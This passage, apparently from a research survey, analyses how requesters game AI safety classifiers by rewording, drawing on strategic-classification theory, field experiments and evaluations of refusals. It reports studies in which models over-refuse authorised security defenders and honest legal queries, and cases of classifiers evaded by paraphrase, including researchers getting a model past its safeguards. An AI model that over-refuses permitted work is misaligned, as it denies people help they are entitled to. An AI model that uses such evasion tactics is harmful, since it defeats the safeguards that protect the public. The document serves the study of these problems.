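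D = T_γ · ln(T_γ/ε), where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ)

is enough. Suppose ε is 0.01. If each later request is worth 10% less to him than the last, the delay is 70 rounds, or ten weeks for someone who sends one request a day. If each is worth only 1% less, the delay is 922 rounds, or about two and a half years. In return, the company can treat his behaviour as almost the same as a best response. Haghtalab and colleagues then adapt a method like that of Dong and colleagues, and its regret less than doubles when T_γ rises from 10 to 100, apart from logarithmic factors.

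When a company has millions of users, a single requester has so little influence on the next classifier that misleading the company is rarely worth the effort. The danger comes from groups that act together or from one person with many accounts.

Waiting to retrain also does nothing to prevent probing. The subject in Haghtalab's model already knows the rule and doesn't need to test it, but a real requester learns about a classifier from its refusals. What he learns stays useful for as long as the company leaves the classifier unchanged. The company can reduce probing by banning or slowing down people who send many variants of a refused message, while still waiting to train on what they sent.

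### Adversaries and people who want an answer

Much research on robust classifiers avoids the question of what people want by assuming an adversary who gains from every mistake the classifier makes. For a classifier that judges intent from prompts, this assumption would mean that malicious people try to get answers and honest people try to get refused.

Sundaram and colleagues model subjects who differ in how much they want acceptance, which covers both this case and Hardt's. They measure how hard a family of rules is to learn by its strategic VC dimension, the size of the largest group of subjects for which the rules can produce every possible combination of decisions after the subjects respond. The company needs more examples when this number is higher.

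For linear classifiers with d features, the dimension is at most d + 1 if a given change costs the same from any starting point, whatever the subjects want. Mixed motives therefore need not increase the amount of data a linear classifier needs. But if costs depend on the starting point, the dimension can be infinite even with two features, and then no fixed number of examples is enough in general. The cost of changing a request probably does depend on the starting point, since deleting a word may ruin one question and leave another intact. The results also assume that the training examples are unaltered and record each subject's preference.

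Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, tested what a designer gains by knowing an opponent's aims. The opponent could slightly alter small photographs of animals and vehicles from ten classes. One kind of opponent benefited only if the classifier mistook an animal for a vehicle or vice versa. The table gives the accuracy of one type of neural network after three kinds of training.

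| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent who wants animals and vehicles confused | Opponent who wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against any mistake | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Against confusing animals with vehicles | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Training against the opponent's actual aim improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points against that opponent and 5 points on unaltered images. If the designer guessed wrong and the opponent wanted any mistake, the same training reduced accuracy by 12 points. The benefit was smaller, about 3 points, when the opponent wanted one animal mistaken for another or one vehicle for another. These confusions are easier to cause, and ordinary adversarial training already concentrates on them.

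Ehrenberg and colleagues leave text for future work. A classifier that only allows or blocks requests would probably gain less than theirs from knowing what requesters want, because each request has only one wrong answer. If its designers know that honest people want answers, they can ignore honest messages altered to look malicious, but they still have to defend against every malicious message altered to look honest.

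### What the logs lack

A company's logs contain the text that requesters finally sent and the company's decisions, but not what the requesters intended or what they would have written without a classifier. The main guarantees depend on different parts of this information.

| Result | What the company must know about possible changes | Needs original inputs? | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
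| Dong and colleagues | The general shape of the costs | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The greatest distance anyone will move | No | Yes |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Every change that is possible | No | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues, unknown graph | A finite list of possible graphs | Yes, in advance | Yes |
| Sundaram and colleagues | The cost function | Yes | Yes |

Three of the five results still hold without the original text, but all five require the true labels. Annotators can supply substitute labels, but if a false story convinces them, the company has no recorded mistake to learn from. With these labels, a bound on mistakes limits only how often the classifier disagrees with the annotators.

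The company is much better off if the label describes the content of the message that arrived. A chemist can judge whether an answer would contain dangerous instructions without knowing who asked for it or how the first draft was worded. The simple majority method still works when requesters choose their messages after studying the classifier, because its guarantee holds for any sequence of messages as long as each label depends only on the message itself. If one of a million candidate rules judges content correctly, the company makes at most 19 mistakes, however many paraphrases there are. But the candidates may not include a correct rule, and the company needs experts to check enough answers to find the mistakes, including harmful answers that nobody reported.

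## What simulations and field experiments show about gaming

Most experiments on strategic classification combine real data with simulated gaming. Researchers take a dataset, assume how hard each feature is to change, and calculate how everyone would respond to a given rule. This can show how much worse a rule performs when its assumptions are somewhat wrong, but not whether people respond as assumed. To test that, researchers in Kenya paid people according to rules they could game, and two economists compared job applications on a freelance platform before and after language models made them easy to write.

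### Spam with assumed costs

Hardt and colleagues took 7,076 comments about places, half of them spam, from Apontador, the Brazilian social network in their spam example. They kept the 15 features that best distinguished spam and measured each in standard deviations. They set the manipulation costs by judgement and call the values rather arbitrary. Removing links, removing phone numbers or gaining followers costs a spammer 1 per unit, while adding words or capital letters costs 0.1.

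They compared their method with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. If the assumed costs were exactly right, the SVM would do very badly, because the cost formula adds up the costs of all changes and treats a negative total as zero. A spammer could remove links at a cost of 1 and lose followers at a cost of -1, for a total cost of zero. With enough such trades, the spammer could get past any linear rule at no cost unless the rule weighted features in proportion to their costs.

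Real spammers can't trade followers for links, so Hardt and colleagues made the test fairer to the SVM. They added a penalty to the true cost function that grows with the square of the distance moved, but left it out of the cost function their own algorithm used. They also gave the algorithm the wrong coefficients, in one comparison at an angle of about 23 degrees from the true ones. Their algorithm was still more accurate than the SVM once spammers gamed a little. Hybrids of the two classifiers often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming better. The simplest hybrid is the SVM with a shifted threshold, which any company could try on an existing classifier.

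Roughly correct cost estimates may therefore be good enough, at least for the kind of error tested. But no spammer changed a message in this experiment, and it is easier to guess what a spammer can't give up than which details of a chemistry question matter to someone who means harm.

### Simulated retraining

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with a public dataset of borrowers, half of whom had defaulted. A bank predicts default from a weighted sum of features. Applicants can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. With a cost that grows with the square of the change, an applicant's best response to a weight θ on a feature is to move from x to

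x′ = x − εθ

so ε measures both how easy gaming is and how sensitive the data are to the model. At ε = 80, one of the values they tried, a weight of 0.01 on a feature leads every applicant to lower it by 0.8. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large, which fits their theorem that it must converge below γ/β. Updating the model by one small step per round, instead of retraining it fully, also converged only for small ε and took longer.

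We can learn little from the simulation about how much harm gaming does. Every applicant's score shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, and the bank could cancel the effect by moving its cutoff. As in Frankel and Kartik's search engine example, gaming destroys information only if some people are better at it than others.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a population in which half of the people could change their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 before anyone responded to it and about 4,200 afterwards. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the regression was still alternating between two versions, with errors of about 1,100 and 8,400. A robust rule, designed to anticipate the responses, had an error of about 7. These numbers are extreme because the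 researchers chose a case in which gaming does great damage, and because the simulated people behave exactly as the designer of the robust rule expects.

### Paying people for how they use their phones

The same researchers then tried their method on real people. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that turn data about their phone use into a credit score, and some borrowers game these apps. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months and then took $30,000 in a day.

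Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants every week instead.

To estimate manipulation costs, the experiment randomly assigned payment rules. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks they received a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the model, a reward of β per action changes a person's behaviour by β/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change, so c can be estimated from the size of the change.

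By these estimates, a reward of one cent per text would lead the average participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call would lead them to make only about 2 more calls. Rewards would barely affect the average length of calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

Björkegren and colleagues built two rules for predicting each characteristic, such as income or intelligence. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The robust rule minimised the error expected after people had responded to the rule. Both used at most three behaviours, so that participants could understand them. The ordinary rule for income paid about $3, plus 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, minus 0.40 cents for each text sent. The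 robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some knew only that, while others saw the exact rule and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table compares what the rule paid people with what it should have paid them given their true characteristics, using the root mean squared error across all characteristics.

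| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted, with the rule disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Observed, with the rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Observed, with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule would have been slightly worse than the ordinary rule if nobody had gamed it, but it was clearly better once people knew the rule. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23% compared with keeping it secret, while disclosing the robust rule instead raised it by only 9.3%.

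Gaming damaged the ordinary rule much less than the model predicted, with an observed error of $4.64 rather than $7.78. People may find it harder to respond to a rule with three parts than to a reward for a single behaviour, and the cap on payments may have limited the largest errors. A designer who trusted the prediction would have been right to choose the robust rule but would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

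The stakes were also low. By the researchers' cost estimates, a best response to the disclosed income rule would have raised a participant's payment by only about five cents a week. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so even without gaming, the rules for predicting them were barely more accurate than paying everyone the same amount.

### What secrecy was worth

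Participants who didn't know the rule were bad at gaming it. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the researchers disclosed the rule. People who wanted to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the ordinary rule rewarded, although these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

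This supports secrecy more than Hardt and colleagues' argument against it suggests. But the participants received one payment a week, and the researchers made sure nobody faced a secret rule after seeing the disclosed rules for the same characteristic. Requesters can test a request-intent classifier far more often, so secrecy probably protects it for a much shorter time.

### Measuring the cost of rewording

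An AI company that wanted to copy the robust rule would need to know how hard it is to reword a request, and the easiest way to find out is to ask people. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared their experimental estimates with answers to hypothetical questions. The answers implied that making calls was only 1.4 times as hard to change as sending texts, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Their model still predicted a smaller error for a robust income rule built on the survey ($3.64) than for a disclosed ordinary one ($3.88), though the error was slightly smaller again for a robust rule built on the experiment ($3.59). For rules predicting intelligence, the survey brought no improvement.

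A company could also run an experiment with paid volunteers, but it would most need to measure how hard it is for malicious requesters to reword their requests, and they are unlikely to volunteer. Skilled testers can stand in for them, though they may be more capable and less motivated. Companies could therefore adapt the Kenyan study's method, but the study doesn't estimate how many malicious requesters would reword a request. That number determines whether the filter in the example of 1,000 requests is worth having.

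Wording is also easier to fake than phone use, since someone who wants credit for ten more calls has to make ten calls. Disguising a prompt is more like giving a false answer in a survey. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, cite Banerjee and colleagues (2018), who found that after a census added a question on flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey to appear poorer. Most owners apparently still told the truth, perhaps out of honesty or because they saw little to gain. Neither reason is likely to keep someone who is planning to hurt people from disguising a prompt.

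### Do people find the best response?

The theory assumes that people respond in the way that benefits them most. Under the ordinary income rule in Kenya, and given the estimated costs of changing behavior, they would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call a week. Participants who knew the rule sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be zero.

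Advice from language models may bring people's responses closer to what the theory predicts. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, three OpenAI models advised 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings on how to divide their effort between features. The models were told what the decision was about but not the scoring rule. The table compares the average increase in score from their advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the increase from the theory's best response.

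| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The models sometimes beat the theory because they recommended more effort than the reward justified. They did well in most settings but failed almost completely on loans. The best response there was to put most effort into taking out more real estate loans, which the classifier happened to reward, and even to lower one's income a little. The models' advice to reduce debt and earn more was sensible but hardly changed the score.

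Advice from a language model therefore works when the classifier rewards what common sense suggests. Developers train request-intent classifiers to recognise what harmless requests look like, and a language model can predict that fairly well without seeing the classifier. Rewording a prompt is probably more like applying for a job than like exploiting the quirks of that credit score, though a requester who can retry may also find the classifier's quirks. The simulation involved no real people, so it doesn't show whether they would follow the advice. It also assumed that people could make the recommended changes, which is more realistic for rewording a prompt than for acquiring computer skills.

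### Planning for the wrong kind of gaming

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, used prospect theory to study what happens when people depart from the best response in predictable ways. According to this theory of how people judge risks, they tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, overestimate small chances, and judge outcomes against a personal reference point. Some will therefore give up even when gaming would benefit them, while others will change more than they need to.

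A classifier built for perfectly rational subjects has too high a threshold if people game less than such subjects would. It then rejects some who deserve acceptance, which Lv and colleagues call over-defense. If people game more, it accepts some who don't deserve it, which they call under-defense.

In simulations on five real datasets and one synthetic one, a classifier built for rational subjects lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy when the subjects were biased instead. On the spam dataset, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.4%. A classifier designed for the biases was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first one against biased subjects. Against rational subjects, its accuracy was within about a point of the first one's on most datasets.

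Much of this advantage follows from the experiment's design. Lv and colleagues simulated the biased behaviour from the same theory they built into the classifier, so the experiment shows how much a classifier gains from a correct guess about people's biases, but not which biases people have. The Kenyan results are real evidence of the problem Lv and colleagues describe, since people did less damage to the ordinary rule than the rational model predicted.

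An AI company that over-defends would refuse honest requests in order to prevent rewording that mostly doesn't happen. This is a real risk with casual requesters, many of whom may give up after a refusal. Biases of this kind should matter less when a requester has a language model reword the request, because the rewording takes him almost no effort and he loses little if it fails.

### Cover letters after language models

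In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a market in which language models did the rewriting. Workers on Freelancer.com apply for jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to a job took effort, and better workers tended to put in more of it, so employers could treat the proposal as a signal of ability.

Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each application matched the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for a worker with a well-tailored application before language models became widely available, but not afterwards.

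To estimate how this loss could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to real data, then simulated hiring with letters that carried no information. Compared with the market before language models, employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The fall in what employers would pay for a tailored letter is closer to direct observation than these simulated figures, although other things on the platform may have changed over the same period.

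Of these studies, this one most resembles the classification of requests, because the subjects changed text, real people judged it, and a tool made the change easy for everyone. The employers' response also fits the theory. They stopped paying extra for a good letter once anyone could produce one, much as Hardt's Jury ignores a feature that everyone can change without effort.

The comparison may understate the problem for requests. A tailored letter was informative because it took work to write, whereas claiming to be a nurse took almost no effort even before language models. A longer explanation with details of a particular ward or laboratory was more like a tailored letter because it was harder to fake, but a language model can now invent those details for someone who has never worked in either place.

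Employers also have information that AI companies often lack. They can look at a freelancer's price, past work and reviews, and they find out fairly soon whether he can do the job.

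## What controlled tests show about how request classifiers treat wording

The theory suggests giving little weight to features that people can easily change, such as the wording of a request. Researchers can test how much weight real systems give to wording by rewording a request, keeping the requested help the same, and comparing the results.

### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from authorised defenders, so every refusal was a false positive. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

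| Feature of the request | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security-sensitive term | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorisation, among requests with a sensitive term | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The 11 sensitive terms included "exploit" and "payload". The claims of authorisation included mentions of the competition or the "blue team", the usual name for the defenders.

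These figures are correlations. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without sensitive terms as semantically equivalent, but they did not match them in pairs, and students who wrote "payload" were probably often asking for different help from those who did not. Refusal rates also varied by task, from 0% for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening.

The way the researchers counted refusals may exaggerate the differences. Their software counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of several set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well include. In a sample of 200 responses, the software counted 50% as refusals and human annotators counted 35%.

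Some of the groups are also small. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 120 requests contained a sensitive term, and that about 10 of those also claimed authorisation. The 50% in the table comes from this last group.

### Removing the claim of authorisation

In one intervention, Campbell and colleagues used a language model to remove claims of authorisation from requests while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the correlations because the tasks stayed the same.

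However, they say they rewrote the refused requests. If they left the others alone, the refusal rate could fall but not rise, because no answered request could become a refusal. Models' responses also vary between attempts, so some of the refused requests might have succeeded if resent unchanged. The drop was also only about 11 requests. A fairer test would have rewritten every request that contained a claim and resent the originals for comparison.

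Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. They sent each prompt with and without an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. Both claims significantly increased refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused. With paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, the supreme court claim raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing even with the claim.

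Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of authority as a sign of harmful intent because people trying to get past safeguards often make them. This could have been a sensible inference from old data. But once a claim leads to more refusals, requesters do better to leave it out. A malicious requester who experiments will soon learn this, while a lawyer who follows the usual advice to tell the model her role may not. The claim then comes mostly from honest people, as attack vocabulary did in the example of 1,000 requests.

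### Why embeddings predicted refusals better than keywords

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They evaluated these classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier that used only sensitive terms and claims of authorisation reached 0.572. Another used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, and reached 0.827.

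Keywords predict poorly here partly because they are rare. About 95% of the requests contained none of the 11 terms, and those requests account for almost nine in ten refusals. A classifier that uses only keywords can't distinguish most requests from one another, so its AUC would be below 0.6 even if both keywords and claims had exactly the effects in the table. An embedding, by contrast, differs for every request and reflects its topic, task and tone.

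Refused requests also tended to have similar embeddings. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful material rather than to a list of forbidden words. That is plausible, but similar embeddings don't show how much wording matters, because an embedding reflects both wording and content. A request to analyse malware resembles a request to write it in both vocabulary and the knowledge required.

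### The same action with a different preamble

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wording by changing the preamble to a request while keeping the requested action the same. The action was to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and other credentials, download them and delete the logs. Three leading models, which the paper does not name, refused when the preamble was openly malicious and complied when it was not. A malicious requester loses nothing by leaving out such a preamble. This single example shows that a preamble can decide the outcome, but not how often it does.

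Linder and colleagues argue that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request, because malicious users can hide their intent. They propose rating each request on five dimensions:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the answer would carry out.
- **Offensive risk:** how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would supply.
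- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often honest people make such requests.

Security experts developed these dimensions by looking for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revising the dimensions when they found one. They ignored stated intent throughout, so the credentials request gets the same ratings with either preamble. Each company can then set its own policy. The strictest of the paper's three example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

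The first three dimensions estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker. The best filter in Hardt's spam example limited the same thing. The other two dimensions estimate what honest people lose when the company refuses. A malicious requester can improve the ratings by asking for less, but a better reason alone will not improve them.

The ratings still depend on some facts that can't be determined from the text. For example, scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities has a large defensive benefit if the requester owns the code and none if he stole it. The framework can also miss an attack spread over many requests that look harmless individually, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge when discussing a 2025 espionage campaign.

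The researchers did not build a classifier from the framework or measure whether it reduces errors. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example about how much expertise a task required.

### The case for inferring intent

Ferrao and colleagues found that classifiers become more accurate when trained to state the user's intent. They took 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection, choosing ones that three classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. About 70% of these were labelled adversarial in WildGuardMix. Annotators wrote 1,724 descriptions of intent, each with a judgement of harm.

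The researchers used these data in four ways:

- In supervised training, a model learned to reproduce the annotator's description and then the label.
- In preference learning, it also learned to prefer the annotator's description to a mistaken one that it had generated itself.
- In distillation, a smaller model learned from explanations that a larger model had written after being given the correct answers.
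- In reinforcement learning, a model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward for the right label. In one version, the reward also depended on how well its description of the intent matched the annotator's.

The table gives average F1 scores on five public test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

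| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 0.749 |
| Llama, supervised training on intents | 0.792 |
| Llama, best version with preference learning | 0.812 |
| Gemma 3 12B without training | 0.802 |
| Gemma, distillation with human-written intents | 0.822 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning with a reward for labels | 0.818 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning with a reward for labels and intents | 0.836 |
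| Best existing safety classifier tested | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 without training | 0.815 |

Not all of these gains come from modelling intent. In one comparison with distillation, replacing the dataset's original labels with the annotators' labels raised the score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding their descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822, so about half of the improvement came from better labels. The preference learning result was also selected. The average over ten repetitions with different mistaken descriptions was 0.795, barely above supervised training. Rewarding accurate intents raised the score from 0.818 to 0.836. This gain is more convincing because both versions had to write out an intent and differed only in the reward.

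"Intent" also has a narrower meaning in this study than in ordinary speech. Annotators had to identify what information or output the user was trying to obtain, without guessing at motives the text didn't support. One prompt wraps a question about aiming in a video game in a story about a sharpshooter in a dystopian future, and the annotator wrote that the user wants tips on improving their aim in the game. Intent in this sense is largely what we have been calling content. Ferrao and colleagues found that supervised classifiers often missed harmful prompts because their own descriptions repeated the prompt's cover story. Much of the benefit may come from learning to identify the help requested regardless of the story, which Linder and colleagues also recommend.

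A classifier may gain less from writing out its reasoning than from learning what to look for. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that gives its verdict immediately performed about as well as a far larger one that reasons first. Generating the larger model's reasoning again changed its majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Either the reasoning adds little, or the usual test sets are too easy for it to help.

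Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, show that a model can recognise a request as misconduct and still help with it. When asked directly, the eight models they tested identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct, but they refused only about a third of those requests when asked to carry them out. Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised the refusal rate from 58% to 87% for misconduct requests and from 2% to 6% for legitimate ones. A reminder of the principles of responsible research worked almost as well, with rates of 86% and 4%. Both instructions may simply have prompted the models to apply standards they had already learned.

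### What a fixed test set measures

None of the prompts in Ferrao's five test sets had been adapted to the new classifiers. Some were disguised, but their writers could not have known how these classifiers would work.

In Perdomo's notation, a fixed test set measures the average of ℓ(z; θ) over requests drawn from D(θ₀), where θ₀ is the set of safeguards in force when the requests were written. The loss after deployment is the average over D(θ). The two averages are equal if nobody responds to the new classifier, but they can differ greatly if many people do.

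In the example of 1,000 requests, filtering on attack vocabulary and removing the most dangerous part of every answer could therefore look equally good on a fixed test, with a loss of 145 each. Once people adapt, the filter's loss rises to 595, while the other policy's loss stays at 145.

Fixed tests are still useful for measuring false positives among people who don't adapt, and for estimating how many careless malicious requesters a classifier would catch. Even these results can be misleading if the classifier was trained on similar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a leading classifier was 85.3% accurate on the full test set but only 33.8% accurate on new prompts not taken from public datasets.

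*CART* (2026) found higher failure rates under adaptive testing than on fixed benchmarks for every model it tested. The adaptive rates measure what a search can find, not how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### Newer classifiers

Small changes in style seem to have little effect on classifiers' verdicts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested classifiers that monitor AI agents. Rewording instructions in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose classifiers at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo did. Translation had a larger effect than rewording on the classifiers that were sensitive to wording.

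How openly a request states its purpose matters much more. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that all four text classifiers tested flagged requests less often when the same intent was worded less explicitly.

Karne also tried to train this weakness out of one classifier. Adding indirect versions of only the harmful requests to the training data taught it to treat indirectness as a sign of harm, and it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. When the training data included direct and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests, style no longer helped predict the label, and this rate fell to 1.1%. The classifier also caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that the protected model would have answered, up from 24% before training. But it flagged about 9% of harmless requests that contained alarming words,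 up from 0.4%. These results also come from fixed test sets.

### Stated context in current models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 security tasks. Each task has three parts: explaining a vulnerability, demonstrating that it is real, and turning it into a working attack. Three experts rated each demonstration by how much work would remain before someone could misuse it. Saebo and colleagues count explanations and the less dangerous demonstrations as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

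Judging content this way is also hard. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. But such a rating can be tested, unlike a guess about someone's intentions. Saebo and colleagues gave two models working demonstrations and asked them to build attacks. On the 27 tasks with the most dangerous demonstrations, one model succeeded 15 times without the demonstration and 26 times with it.

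Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. They rejected all demonstrations and attacks, however experts rated them. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, behaved almost exactly like a crude content-based rule that allows explanations and refuses everything else. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at telling demonstrations apart, refusing 93.0% of the less dangerous ones but only 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. The three open models rarely refused anything.

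It is often unclear whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate classifier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier's share of refusals depended heavily on what text the test gave it to read. In *CyberDualEval*, 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the provider's content filters or from an automatic switch to another model, so the results mostly describe those filters.

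Saebo and colleagues added one of four explanations to the request on 50 of the tasks: coursework, defensive work, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark. The explanations had little effect on three of the five models in this test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and opposite effects on the other two.

| Model | Result | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
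|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe requests it helped with | 39 of 73 | 27 to 37 of 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky requests it refused | 42 of 77 | 16 to 39 of 77 |

Campbell and colleagues found that explanations led to more refusals of legitimate work, and one of the five models shows the same pattern. The smallest changes in the table are only two or three requests, and each model had a single attempt at each request, so these changes could easily be chance. The largest changes are less likely to be. An honest defender could lose Opus 5.5's help by explaining what she was doing, while a few sentences that nobody had checked could get a malicious requester more help from GPT-5.6 Terra.

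## What records of deployed safeguards show

People can adapt their requests to a deployed classifier, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. The companies that run the models hold nearly all the records of what happens after deployment, and Anthropic has disclosed much of what it holds.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to Fable 5

Sharma and colleagues described Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. A language model wrote the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to permit and restrict. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring controlled chemicals. The rules describe content, not the requester's reasons. The researchers also paraphrased and translated the examples without changing their meaning, which should teach a classifier to treat different wordings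 of the same request alike.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on live Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. But they wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Few people ask Claude about advanced chemistry, so the average over all traffic doesn't show this difference, but those people bear most of the social burden.

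The evidence about determined opponents comes from an earlier prototype, which outside testers spent over 3,000 hours trying to get past, largely without success. That prototype also refused far more requests than the later version. In automated tests, the later version blocked over 95% of attempts to get past the safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. Sharma and colleagues therefore didn't show that one system could both withstand months of human effort and rarely refuse honest users.

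Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic has since upgraded its filters. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use and which surpasses all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker Opus model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch.

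The margin works like the school requiring 140 books when the better students start with 100. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier gets only the help inside the margin, which is probably harmless. This protects the company as long as rewording makes a request look only a little safer, but no margin is wide enough if a false reason can make the most dangerous request look plainly innocent.

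### Three adjustments in one summer

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models, trained a new classifier and restored general access to Fable on July 1. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1* describe later changes that narrowed the filters.

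| Date | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with very broad filters | Almost all biology queries blocked |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases; more harmless coding requests flagged |
| August 7 | New rules and training data for biology | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| Launch of Fable 5.1 | More precise cybersecurity filters; searching for vulnerabilities allowed | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |

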